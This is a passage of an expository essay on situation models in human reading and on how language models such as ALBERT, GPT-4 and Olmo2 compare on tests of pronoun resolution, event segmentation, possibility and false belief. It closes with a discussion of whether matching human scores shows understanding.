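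This also affects ordinary interpretation. After reading "John walked past the car up into the house. The windows were dirty", people take the windows to be the house's. If they read instead that John *was walking* past the car on his way to the house, they take the windows to be the car's.

### Five things to keep track of

Location is only part of most situations. Zwaan and Radvansky describe the *event-indexing model*, a theory in which readers link each new event to earlier ones along five dimensions: time, space, causation, intention and protagonist.

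In Zwaan and Radvansky's example, Peter takes a lift to the fifth floor to find out what his professor thought of his draft. He walks to the professor's office and knocks, and the professor looks up from his work. As people read each clause, they build a *current model* of the event it describes, then add it to an *integrated model* of the story so far. Zwaan and Radvansky call this addition *updating*.

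| Dimension | What the reader works out about Peter |
|---|---|
| Time | The story doesn't jump forwards or back, so the events follow one another |
| Space | Peter is still in the building with the lift |
| Causation | The professor looks up because Peter knocks |
| Intention | Peter takes the lift and knocks because he wants to hear about his draft |
| Protagonist | "He" is Peter, who is probably a student |

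A new event should be easier to add to the integrated model the more dimensions it shares with the relevant part of that model. The relevant part may come from earlier in the story than the latest sentence. If Peter stops to chat with a fellow student outside the lift, readers should keep his goal in mind until he reaches the professor. If the story pauses after he knocks on the door to describe how he struggled with the draft last week, they should keep the knock in mind, because the next event will follow from it.

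The theory is broader than the evidence for it. Zwaan and Radvansky point out that nearly all the experiments had studied one dimension at a time, often without controlling for the others, and they allow that further research may add more dimensions. Even so, the five dimensions help show how narrow most world-state experiments on language models are, since these mainly test where objects are and what condition they are in.

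Situation models also affect how people read the next word. Zwaan and Radvansky cite experiments by Hess, Foss and Carroll in which people named the last word of a sentence. Their speed depended on how well the word fitted the situation, not just on its associations with earlier words in the sentence.

### Understanding a story without words

If a situation model represents events rather than sentences, it shouldn't matter much how someone learns about the events. Zwaan and Radvansky report that students who watched a short film and students who heard a matching story recalled the events in a similar order and structure. In another study, students who were good at understanding written stories also tended to be good at understanding spoken stories (a correlation of 0.92) and stories told in pictures (0.82). The correlation between spoken and picture stories was 0.72. Skill with words alone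 probably doesn't explain the correlations with picture stories.

People also combine language and vision as they listen. McClelland and colleagues describe experiments in which people saw a full wine glass and an empty beer glass. They looked at the wine glass when they heard "The man will drink" and at the beer glass when they heard "The man drank". They were evidently relating the words to a situation before the sentence had finished.

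Evidence from the brain supports the same conclusion. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish knowledge of the rules and patterns of language from the ability to use language in the world, which includes building situation models. Knowledge of the rules and patterns depends on the *language network*, a set of connected areas typically in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas respond when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, sort objects or events into categories, or reason about what someone else is thinking.

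Damage to these areas can cause *global aphasia*, the loss of almost all language. Some people with this condition can still play chess, reason about cause and effect, and handle complicated social situations. This is indirect evidence about reading, because someone who can't understand sentences can't build a situation model from them. But causation and intention are two of a situation model's five dimensions, and people can evidently reason about both without the language network. Readers probably use the same abilities to follow a story.

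McClelland and colleagues propose that different areas of the cortex represent different kinds of information about a situation, while the medial temporal lobe quickly stores the combined pattern for later use. Their proposal is a sketch of how brains represent situations, and it doesn't show that a machine needs separate parts for language and situations.

### How much readers build

Unlike most readers of stories, the students in the building experiments had memorized the plan and knew that questions about locations were coming. Some of these questions named the character, as in "Wilbur, lamp", to make sure that readers kept track of where he was. *Mental Models and Narrative Comprehension* (1993) tested what happened without them and found that readers built detailed models only when the questions included the character.

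Bower and Morrow had anticipated the complaint that their method made people read unnaturally. They replied that nobody can discover what readers naturally understand without testing them, and cited evidence that people reading newspaper stories normally remember only slightly less than people reading for a test. But the 1993 result directly concerns what the building experiments measured. Zwaan and Radvansky accept that there is no strong evidence that readers keep track of space unless something prompts them to, though they clearly can.

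Readers' goals also affect the inferences they make. Readers who learn that Terry was unhappy with his dental *health* and phoned the dentist are quicker to answer whether dentists require appointments than readers who learn that he was unhappy with his dental *bill*. The difference disappears when readers are told to proofread. Zwaan and Radvansky conclude that some language tasks don't need a situation model but that all comprehension does. This is a reasonable description of proofreading, but if researchers apply it to every case in which they find no model, the claim that comprehension requires one can't be tested.

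Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff raised a more general challenge in 1992. Their *minimalist hypothesis*, described in *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension* (Nguyen, 2024), is that readers look for connections to distant parts of a text only when the current sentence fails to connect to the ones just before it. Suppose we read on the first page of a story that Mary is a vegetarian, and on the third she sits down in a restaurant, reads the menu and orders a steak. The sentences about the restaurant fit together, so a minimalist reader would have no reason to think back to the first page.

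The rival *resonance model* predicts that the steak will remind readers of Mary's diet, because reading constantly activates memories that share features with the current sentence. Readers wouldn't need a complete, up-to-date model of Mary for this either. They could store separate facts and retrieve the relevant ones when needed, much as some language models seem to do with the contents of boxes.

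Even researchers who believe in situation models accept that some inferences come late. In *Situation-Based Inferences During Narrative Comprehension*, Morrow, Bower and Greenspan (1990) distinguish inferences based on the situation from those based on the text. They think readers don't draw the text-based ones when a sentence first suggests them.

Readers also make mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues argue that people often settle for a "good-enough" interpretation, which is adequate for the task at hand but may be incomplete or wrong. McClelland and colleagues likewise describe understanding as an interpretation that can be incomplete or inaccurate and that depends on the reader's purpose.

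Background knowledge also helps readers remember a text. In one study that Zwaan and Radvansky describe, third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little about the sport recalled 42%. The older children were presumably better readers in general, but the younger ones could use their knowledge of soccer to build a model of the match.

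Researchers also disagree about what situation models are made of. The traditional view is that they are networks of propositions. The alternative, *perceptual simulation*, is that readers partly re-create what it would be like to see or act in the scene. Both views can explain why readers in the building experiments take longer to answer questions about more distant rooms. Readers might be looking across a simulated building, but Bower and Morrow show that a network would produce the same pattern if activation spread from each room to the ones linked to it. They also note that people can either scan a mental image continuously or jump straight to another part, depending on their instructions.

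If human situation models are networks of propositions, a system that learns only from text could in principle build the same kind of model. If they are partly perceptual, the system would have to build a different kind, though it could still represent the situation accurately.

These doubts don't rule out situation models, but they weaken any demand that a machine keep a complete, constantly updated model of everything it reads, because people don't seem to do this either. It would be fairer to ask whether a machine can work out the situation when a task requires it. A reader who misses what is odd about Mary's steak can usually explain it once somebody points it out.

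### Five marks to test for

The experiments on people suggest five signs of a situation model that researchers can look for in any system that reads.

1. *Inference to unstated facts.* After reading about the jam and the poisoned knife, the system should treat the bread as dangerous.
2. *Updating.* McClelland and colleagues describe a cooler of beer that John leaves behind while he plays volleyball. If somebody takes the beer out, he should find on his return that it is gone. If somebody takes the ice out, he should find that it is warm. The system's expectations should change accordingly, however much text comes in between.
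3. *Accessibility by closeness in the situation.* Things near the character, or on the character's mind, should be easier to retrieve than things equally recent in the text. This is the least reasonable mark to insist on, because it may reflect the limits of human attention. A system that could consult every part of a situation equally easily wouldn't understand it any less.
4. *Indifference to wording.* The system should respond in the same way to two descriptions of the same situation, as with the turtles on the log. It should respond differently when an equally small change of wording alters the situation, as with the turtles beside it.
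5. *Handling of indeterminacy.* If the cup is to the left of both the plate and the jug, the system should accept either order of the plate and the jug without assuming one of them. People find such descriptions harder than those that fit a single layout, so a machine that also finds them harder isn't necessarily reading in a less human way.

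## How language models compare with human readers

Researchers have tested language models for all five signs of a situation model, though more thoroughly for some than for others. Most of the results come from older models. Even a 2026 study that followed models through training used model families from 2024 or earlier, because it needed saved copies from many stages of training. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a failure on these tests shows only that a particular model lacked an ability, which training on text might still produce. Successes remain informative as models improve, because a single model trained only on text is enough to show that such training can produce an ability.

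### Bottles and cups

In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was empty", readers take "it" to be the bottle. If the last word is "full", they take "it" to be the cup. The sentence doesn't mention that pouring empties one container and fills the other, so readers have to supply that knowledge. Researchers call such sentence pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

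Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, used 200 of these pairs to compare models with people. They hid the pronoun and checked which of the two nouns a model rated as more probable in its place. A pair counted only if the model chose correctly in both sentences, so a model that always favoured the bottle would score zero. The largest version of ALBERT, an older text-trained model that learns by filling in gaps, got 31.5% of pairs right. GPT-4, which answered questions about the sentences instead, got 51.0%, or 67.3% when prompted to reason step by step. The 199 people tested got 94.1%.

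The gap was much smaller on single sentences, where GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 82% and people scored 87%. Nobody can score higher on pairs than on single sentences, so people's 94.1% on pairs presumably comes from pooling the roughly 20 answers given to each sentence. Pooling removes occasional individual mistakes, but it doesn't help a model that makes the same mistake nearly every time. This may be why GPT-4 falls so much further behind on pairs.

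ALBERT's low score also understates its sensitivity to the situation. Changing the last word shifted its preference in the right direction in 81.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 81.5% includes pairs where it still preferred the wrong noun in one of the sentences.

### A route through ALBERT

To find out how the last word affects the choice of noun, Yamakoshi and colleagues took pairs that ALBERT had got right and ran it on both sentences. They then replaced the activations for one word at one layer with those from the other sentence. If A is the correct noun and B the other one, the effect of the swap is

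E = (P(A) / P(B) before the swap) ÷ (P(A) / P(B) after the swap)

If the odds of "bottle" over "cup" fall from 4 to 1 before the swap to 1 to 2 after it, E is 8. A value above 1 means the original activations helped ALBERT choose correctly.

In the early layers, swapping the activations for "empty" and "full" greatly changed ALBERT's choice. This effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12. Swaps at the pronoun's position began to affect the choice at layer 6, swaps at other words in the sentence at layer 7, and swaps at the two nouns at layer 9. Information from the last word therefore seems to spread through the sentence before it reaches the nouns.

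The researchers next intervened on ALBERT's attention heads, and 23 of the 64 had a significant effect. Two of them carry information from the last word to neutral places in the sentence. In one example this was a comma, where the model may collect information about a whole phrase. Two other heads carry the information to the nouns, and another head in the last layer links the pronoun's position to one of those nouns.

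ALBERT might use this route for every pronoun, whether or not the situation matters. To check, Yamakoshi and colleagues made versions of the sentences in which grammar alone gives the answer. In one, the water goes into "the cups" and the sentence ends with "until they were" and one more word. Even with the pronoun and the last word hidden, the verb "were" shows that the pronoun is plural. In these versions, information travelled much more directly, from the verb to the pronoun's position. They also swapped activations between sentences that ended in synonyms, such as "full" and "filled". This had no significant effect, so the route doesn't merely carry the identity of a word.

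These results show that ALBERT combines the last word with other parts of the sentence when the answer depends on the situation. They are weaker evidence that it builds a model of that situation. Yamakoshi and colleagues traced how information moved through the model, but they didn't read a state such as "the bottle is now empty" from its internal activity, as researchers did with the discs on an Othello board.

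They also raise the possibility that ALBERT relied on word associations. A reader could guess that "pie" fits "was tasty" better than "boat" does without reading the rest of the sentence. To test this, they checked whether the last word's initial representation, before any processing, was closer to that of the correct noun. This method solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT had got right, depending on how they measured closeness. Simple word associations thus explain little of ALBERT's success, though more complicated ones might explain more. If ALBERT does build a situation model, it might contain only enough to settle the pronoun.

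### What can and can't happen

Readers need general knowledge about which events are possible in order to fill in what a text leaves out. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this knowledge in 11 models of up to 13 billion parameters. They used four categories of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). Earlier studies had found that the probability a model gives to a sentence is a poor indicator of the category of event it describes.

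For each two categories, Lepori and colleagues took pairs of closely matched sentences, subtracted one sentence's activations at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction, v, in the model's activations. If x₊ and x₋ are the activations for a probable and an impossible sentence, the method classifies the pair correctly when

x₊ · v > x₋ · v

that is, when the probable sentence lies further along the direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked on average as well as sentence probability or better for every pair of categories tested on new data. It remained better on deliberately difficult pairs, including some that use the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". As models grew larger or trained for longer, they first separated inconceivable events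 from the rest. The distinction between improbable and impossible events, which young children also find hard, came last.

Lepori and colleagues then tried to predict what share of people would call an event possible. They fitted a simple statistical model to human answers, using either a sentence's position along three of these directions or the sentence's probability. The table gives some of the results for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

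| Someone is about to... | Predicted from directions (%) | Predicted from sentence probability (%) | People who said "possible" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94 | 59 | 100 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67 | 63 | 53 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25 | 60 | 5 |
| clean a cloud | 9 | 57 | 5 |

The model's activations therefore contain much better information about what is possible than one would guess from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. But this is knowledge that readers bring to a story, closer to a schema than to a model of one situation. There is only preliminary evidence that the models use these directions when they write.

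### Dogs, cats and new events

A situation changes when something new enters it. "Arthur owns a dog" introduces a dog, so the next sentence can be "It has a red collar." After "Arthur doesn't own a dog", that sentence would be odd. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 were sensitive to this difference. For each context C, they compared a continuation about the dog, R, with a neutral one such as "It's not a big deal", N, by calculating

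P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C))

This number should be higher when there is a dog, and it nearly always was. The models did similarly well with "Sue managed to write a book" and "Sue failed to write a book", but they performed at chance on "I know that Michael baked a cake" and "I doubt that Michael baked a cake". People didn't behave quite as linguists predict either. Many accepted "It is very noisy at night" as a continuation of "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", apparently because they took the noise as the reason for the doubt.

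A model could pass this test just by learning that sentences with "not" or "failed" rarely lead to a description of something called "it". Schuster and Linzen therefore used contexts with two animals, such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat." After this sentence, "The dog follows him wherever he goes" makes sense but "The cat follows him wherever he goes" doesn't. All the models had trouble with these contexts, and their successes weren't systematic. This finding is about GPT-3, and later models have done far better at tracking objects that a story does introduce.

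Readers also divide a story into events, and they tend to agree about where one ends and the next begins. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, asked GPT-3 to copy out stories and start a new line at each new event. They compared its boundaries with those that people had marked by pressing a key while listening. They measured the distance between two sets of boundaries as the share of sentence breaks on which they disagree. For a story called "Pieman", GPT-3's average distance from the consensus of 205 listeners was 0.261, while the average listener's was 0.281.

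GPT-3 beating the average listener is weak evidence, because this measure favours anyone who marks few boundaries. The reported distances imply that the story has about 94 sentence breaks, and the consensus had 19 boundaries. Someone who marked none would be about 0.20 from the consensus, closer than either GPT-3 or the average listener. Better evidence is that GPT-3's boundaries matched the consensus more closely than they did when the researchers shuffled the order of the sentences. The probability GPT-3 gave to a new line also correlated with the share of listeners pressing the key, at 0.31 for "Pieman" but only 0.09 for a longer story.

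*Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (Panela, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4, Llama 3.0 and 20 people who marked boundaries on printed extracts from a memoir. It measured agreement by correlation, which avoids the problem with sparse boundaries. At GPT-4's less random settings, readers agreed with it more than with one another, but this didn't hold for Llama 3.0.

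GPT-4's event boundaries were very similar to those of human readers, but this is weak evidence that it has a situation model. Both studies asked the models to mark each boundary by starting a new line, and writers often start a new paragraph where one event ends and another begins. A model could place its boundaries well just by predicting where a writer would start a paragraph.

### Where the wine is, and where David thinks it is

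In one passage used in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026), David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. He returns, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The right continuation is "garage", because David doesn't know the wine has moved. In other versions he watches Marta move it, and the right continuation is "fridge".

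Rivière and colleagues used 192 such passages and compared the probabilities that models gave to the two locations at many points during training. They also replaced the endings with questions about the situation itself, such as where an object was at the start or end of the story and who had moved it. This let them test whether models learn to track the facts before they learn to attribute beliefs.

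Only the two larger Olmo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, got noticeably better at the belief questions, and only late in the main stage of training. Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, which had trained on less than a tenth as much text, stayed around chance. In the 13-billion-parameter Olmo2 model, accuracy about where the object was and who had moved it generally improved earlier than accuracy about beliefs, and reached a higher level. We would expect this order if attributing beliefs depends on tracking the facts.

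The model's answers were inconsistent. It couldn't reliably name the person who had first put the object in place, and tended to name the one who moved it later. When the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", it favoured the garage, although Marta had put the wine in the fridge. It favoured the garage more strongly when David hadn't seen the move, although what David saw has no bearing on what Marta knows. The model may therefore have relied on several separate cues rather than a single account of who did what and who saw it.

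### Dishes that stay in focus

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, ran a test of accessibility that resembles the human experiment with the sweatshirt. In one of their stories, Rob either "washed the dishes" or "was washing the dishes". Alisha then waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. After several sentences about her terrible day, the story ends, "Suddenly there was a loud noise." Both versions mention the dishes at the same point, but only in the second might Rob still be washing them. Earlier experiments had found that an event that is still going on stays in focus for human readers several sentences later.

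The researchers gave 16 such stories to seven models, including GPT-4o, and varied the wording and format of each prompt in 30 ways. To measure focus, they asked the models to fill in the missing letters of a word that could be a noun from the sentence about Rob. Just after that sentence, the models responded roughly as people do. At the end of the story, the models produced the noun a third less often on average, and the difference between the two versions shrank. Distance in the text evidently affected their answers more than whether the event was over. De Langis and colleagues advise caution, because a model's attention works very differently from human working memory.

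They also asked why there was a loud noise. Like people, the models gave the dishes as the cause more often if Rob was still washing them. Most models did so less often than people, although larger models came closer. When Rob had already washed the dishes, about a third of people still gave them as the cause, while the models rarely did. De Langis and colleagues think this shows that people interpret stories more flexibly. It could also mean that the models interpreted the past tense more literally, which is less human but not obviously worse.

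### Wording and unfinished events

The situation in the wine story is the same whether the last sentence is about what David thinks or where he goes. Averaged over training, the largest Olmo2 model got 67.5% of the false-belief passages right when the last sentence used a verb like "thinks", but 29.5% when it didn't. When David had seen the move, the model got 50.3% right with such a verb and 78.1% without. The verb therefore made the model more likely to choose the old location, whether or not David had seen the move. Further training on instructions and preferences improved results on false-belief passages without such a verb, but the bias remained.

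One plausible explanation is that writers mostly mention what somebody thinks when that person may be wrong. It would be odd to write "Marta thinks the wine is in the fridge" just after she has put it there. The model may have learned this pattern from human writing and applied it even where the situation shows that the person is right. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness when it drew different conclusions from equivalent descriptions of who sat where.

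Those seating puzzles also test whether a model can leave a question open, because the descriptions often allow more than one arrangement. Ordinary sentences about unfinished events can test the same ability. For example, "Lena was running down the stairs" leaves open whether she reached the bottom. De Langis and colleagues asked models whether statements about the outcome of such events were true or false, and allowed "both" and "can't decide" as answers.

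| Story | Statement | Expected answer | Models (% as expected) | People (% as expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88 | 88 |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89 | 93 |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18 | 71 |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35 | 61 |

The models matched people on finished events but did far worse on unfinished ones, where they mostly answered as if Lena had arrived. However, the expected answers for unfinished events are debatable. Someone who was running down the stairs early in a story may well be downstairs by the end, so "can't decide" seems the best answer, but this test counts it as wrong. Still, the models rarely left the question open, giving an answer other than true or false in only 9% of cases.

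### Whether the comparison is fair

A language model has access to all the earlier text each time it predicts a word. People in many of the classic experiments heard a sentence once and had to remember it, so a model's advantage on such a test may come from this access. It also makes tests of what a reader keeps in mind hard to interpret, because a model can retrieve details from the earlier text when it needs them.

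Michelmann and colleagues note that GPT-3 also had the text after a possible boundary, while their listeners had to decide from what they had already heard. When the listeners heard "Pieman" a second time, their boundaries moved closer to the consensus, and GPT-3's advantage was no longer significant. But the listeners could hear pauses and intonation that were missing from GPT-3's transcript. A fairer comparison gives people and models the same text and lets both look back, as Panela and colleagues did with their printed extracts.

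Published test items may also be in a model's training data. Winograd schemas have been public since at least 2011, so GPT-4 could have learned some of the answers. The risk is smaller for event boundaries, which came from people's markings and key presses. But Panela and colleagues took their extracts from a published memoir and removed the paragraph breaks, which GPT-4 might have remembered from the book. New versions of old tests are therefore more informative. Rivière and colleagues added their questions about Marta's beliefs to passages that were already public, and these questions helped expose the model's incoherence.

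Another difference is that the Olmo2 models were trained on far more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime before they could answer any of the belief questions reliably. This is a good reason to doubt that they learn as children do, but it doesn't show that what they eventually learn is any less a form of understanding.

### What a match would prove

Psychologists infer a reader's situation model from slow responses, mistaken memories and answers to questions, because they can't observe it directly. If understanding a story means building such a model, it seems arbitrary to accept this evidence for people and reject it for a machine that passes the same tests. The evidence for machines could even be stronger, because researchers can copy activations from one sentence to another inside the language model ALBERT, which they can't do in a reader's brain.

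This argument from parity is sound up to a point, but equal scores aren't always equally strong evidence. A score supports one explanation only to the extent that it makes others unlikely, and the other possible explanations are different for models. Few people who resolve the pronoun in the bottle sentence have memorized published answers or absorbed the statistics of trillions of words. Until researchers rule out such explanations for a model, its score is weaker evidence than a person's. Psychologists hold human readers to a similar standard. For example, they found that people built detailed mental models of a building only if the questions prompted them to.

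Even a well-controlled match between language models and human readers might prove only a limited claim. Yamakoshi and colleagues distinguish between behaving on a particular task as if one had a situation model and building the same kind of situation model as people do. Two systems can give the same answers by different means, so researchers have to examine the means separately. But a difference in means doesn't by itself count against the language model, since people may also use more than one kind of representation when they read.

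A sceptic can also reject parity by arguing that comprehension consists in having a situation model with the right kind of history. Someone who reads about pouring water has poured it, and has felt a bottle get lighter as it empties. On this view, her situation model is about bottles because it gets its content from perception and action, and a language model could have a state with the same structure that wasn't about bottles.

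This reply is consistent, but it implies that test results can't show whether a model understands, so the sceptic has to stop citing the errors about Marta and Lena as evidence that it doesn't. The sceptic also has to explain how readers follow stories about things they have never seen or touched, and can say that they assemble these from things they have experienced. A defender can answer that a language model assembles its situations from the words of people who had experiences of their own. The disagreement is then about whether content can pass from a mind to another system through text, and better scores on these tests wouldn't settle it.
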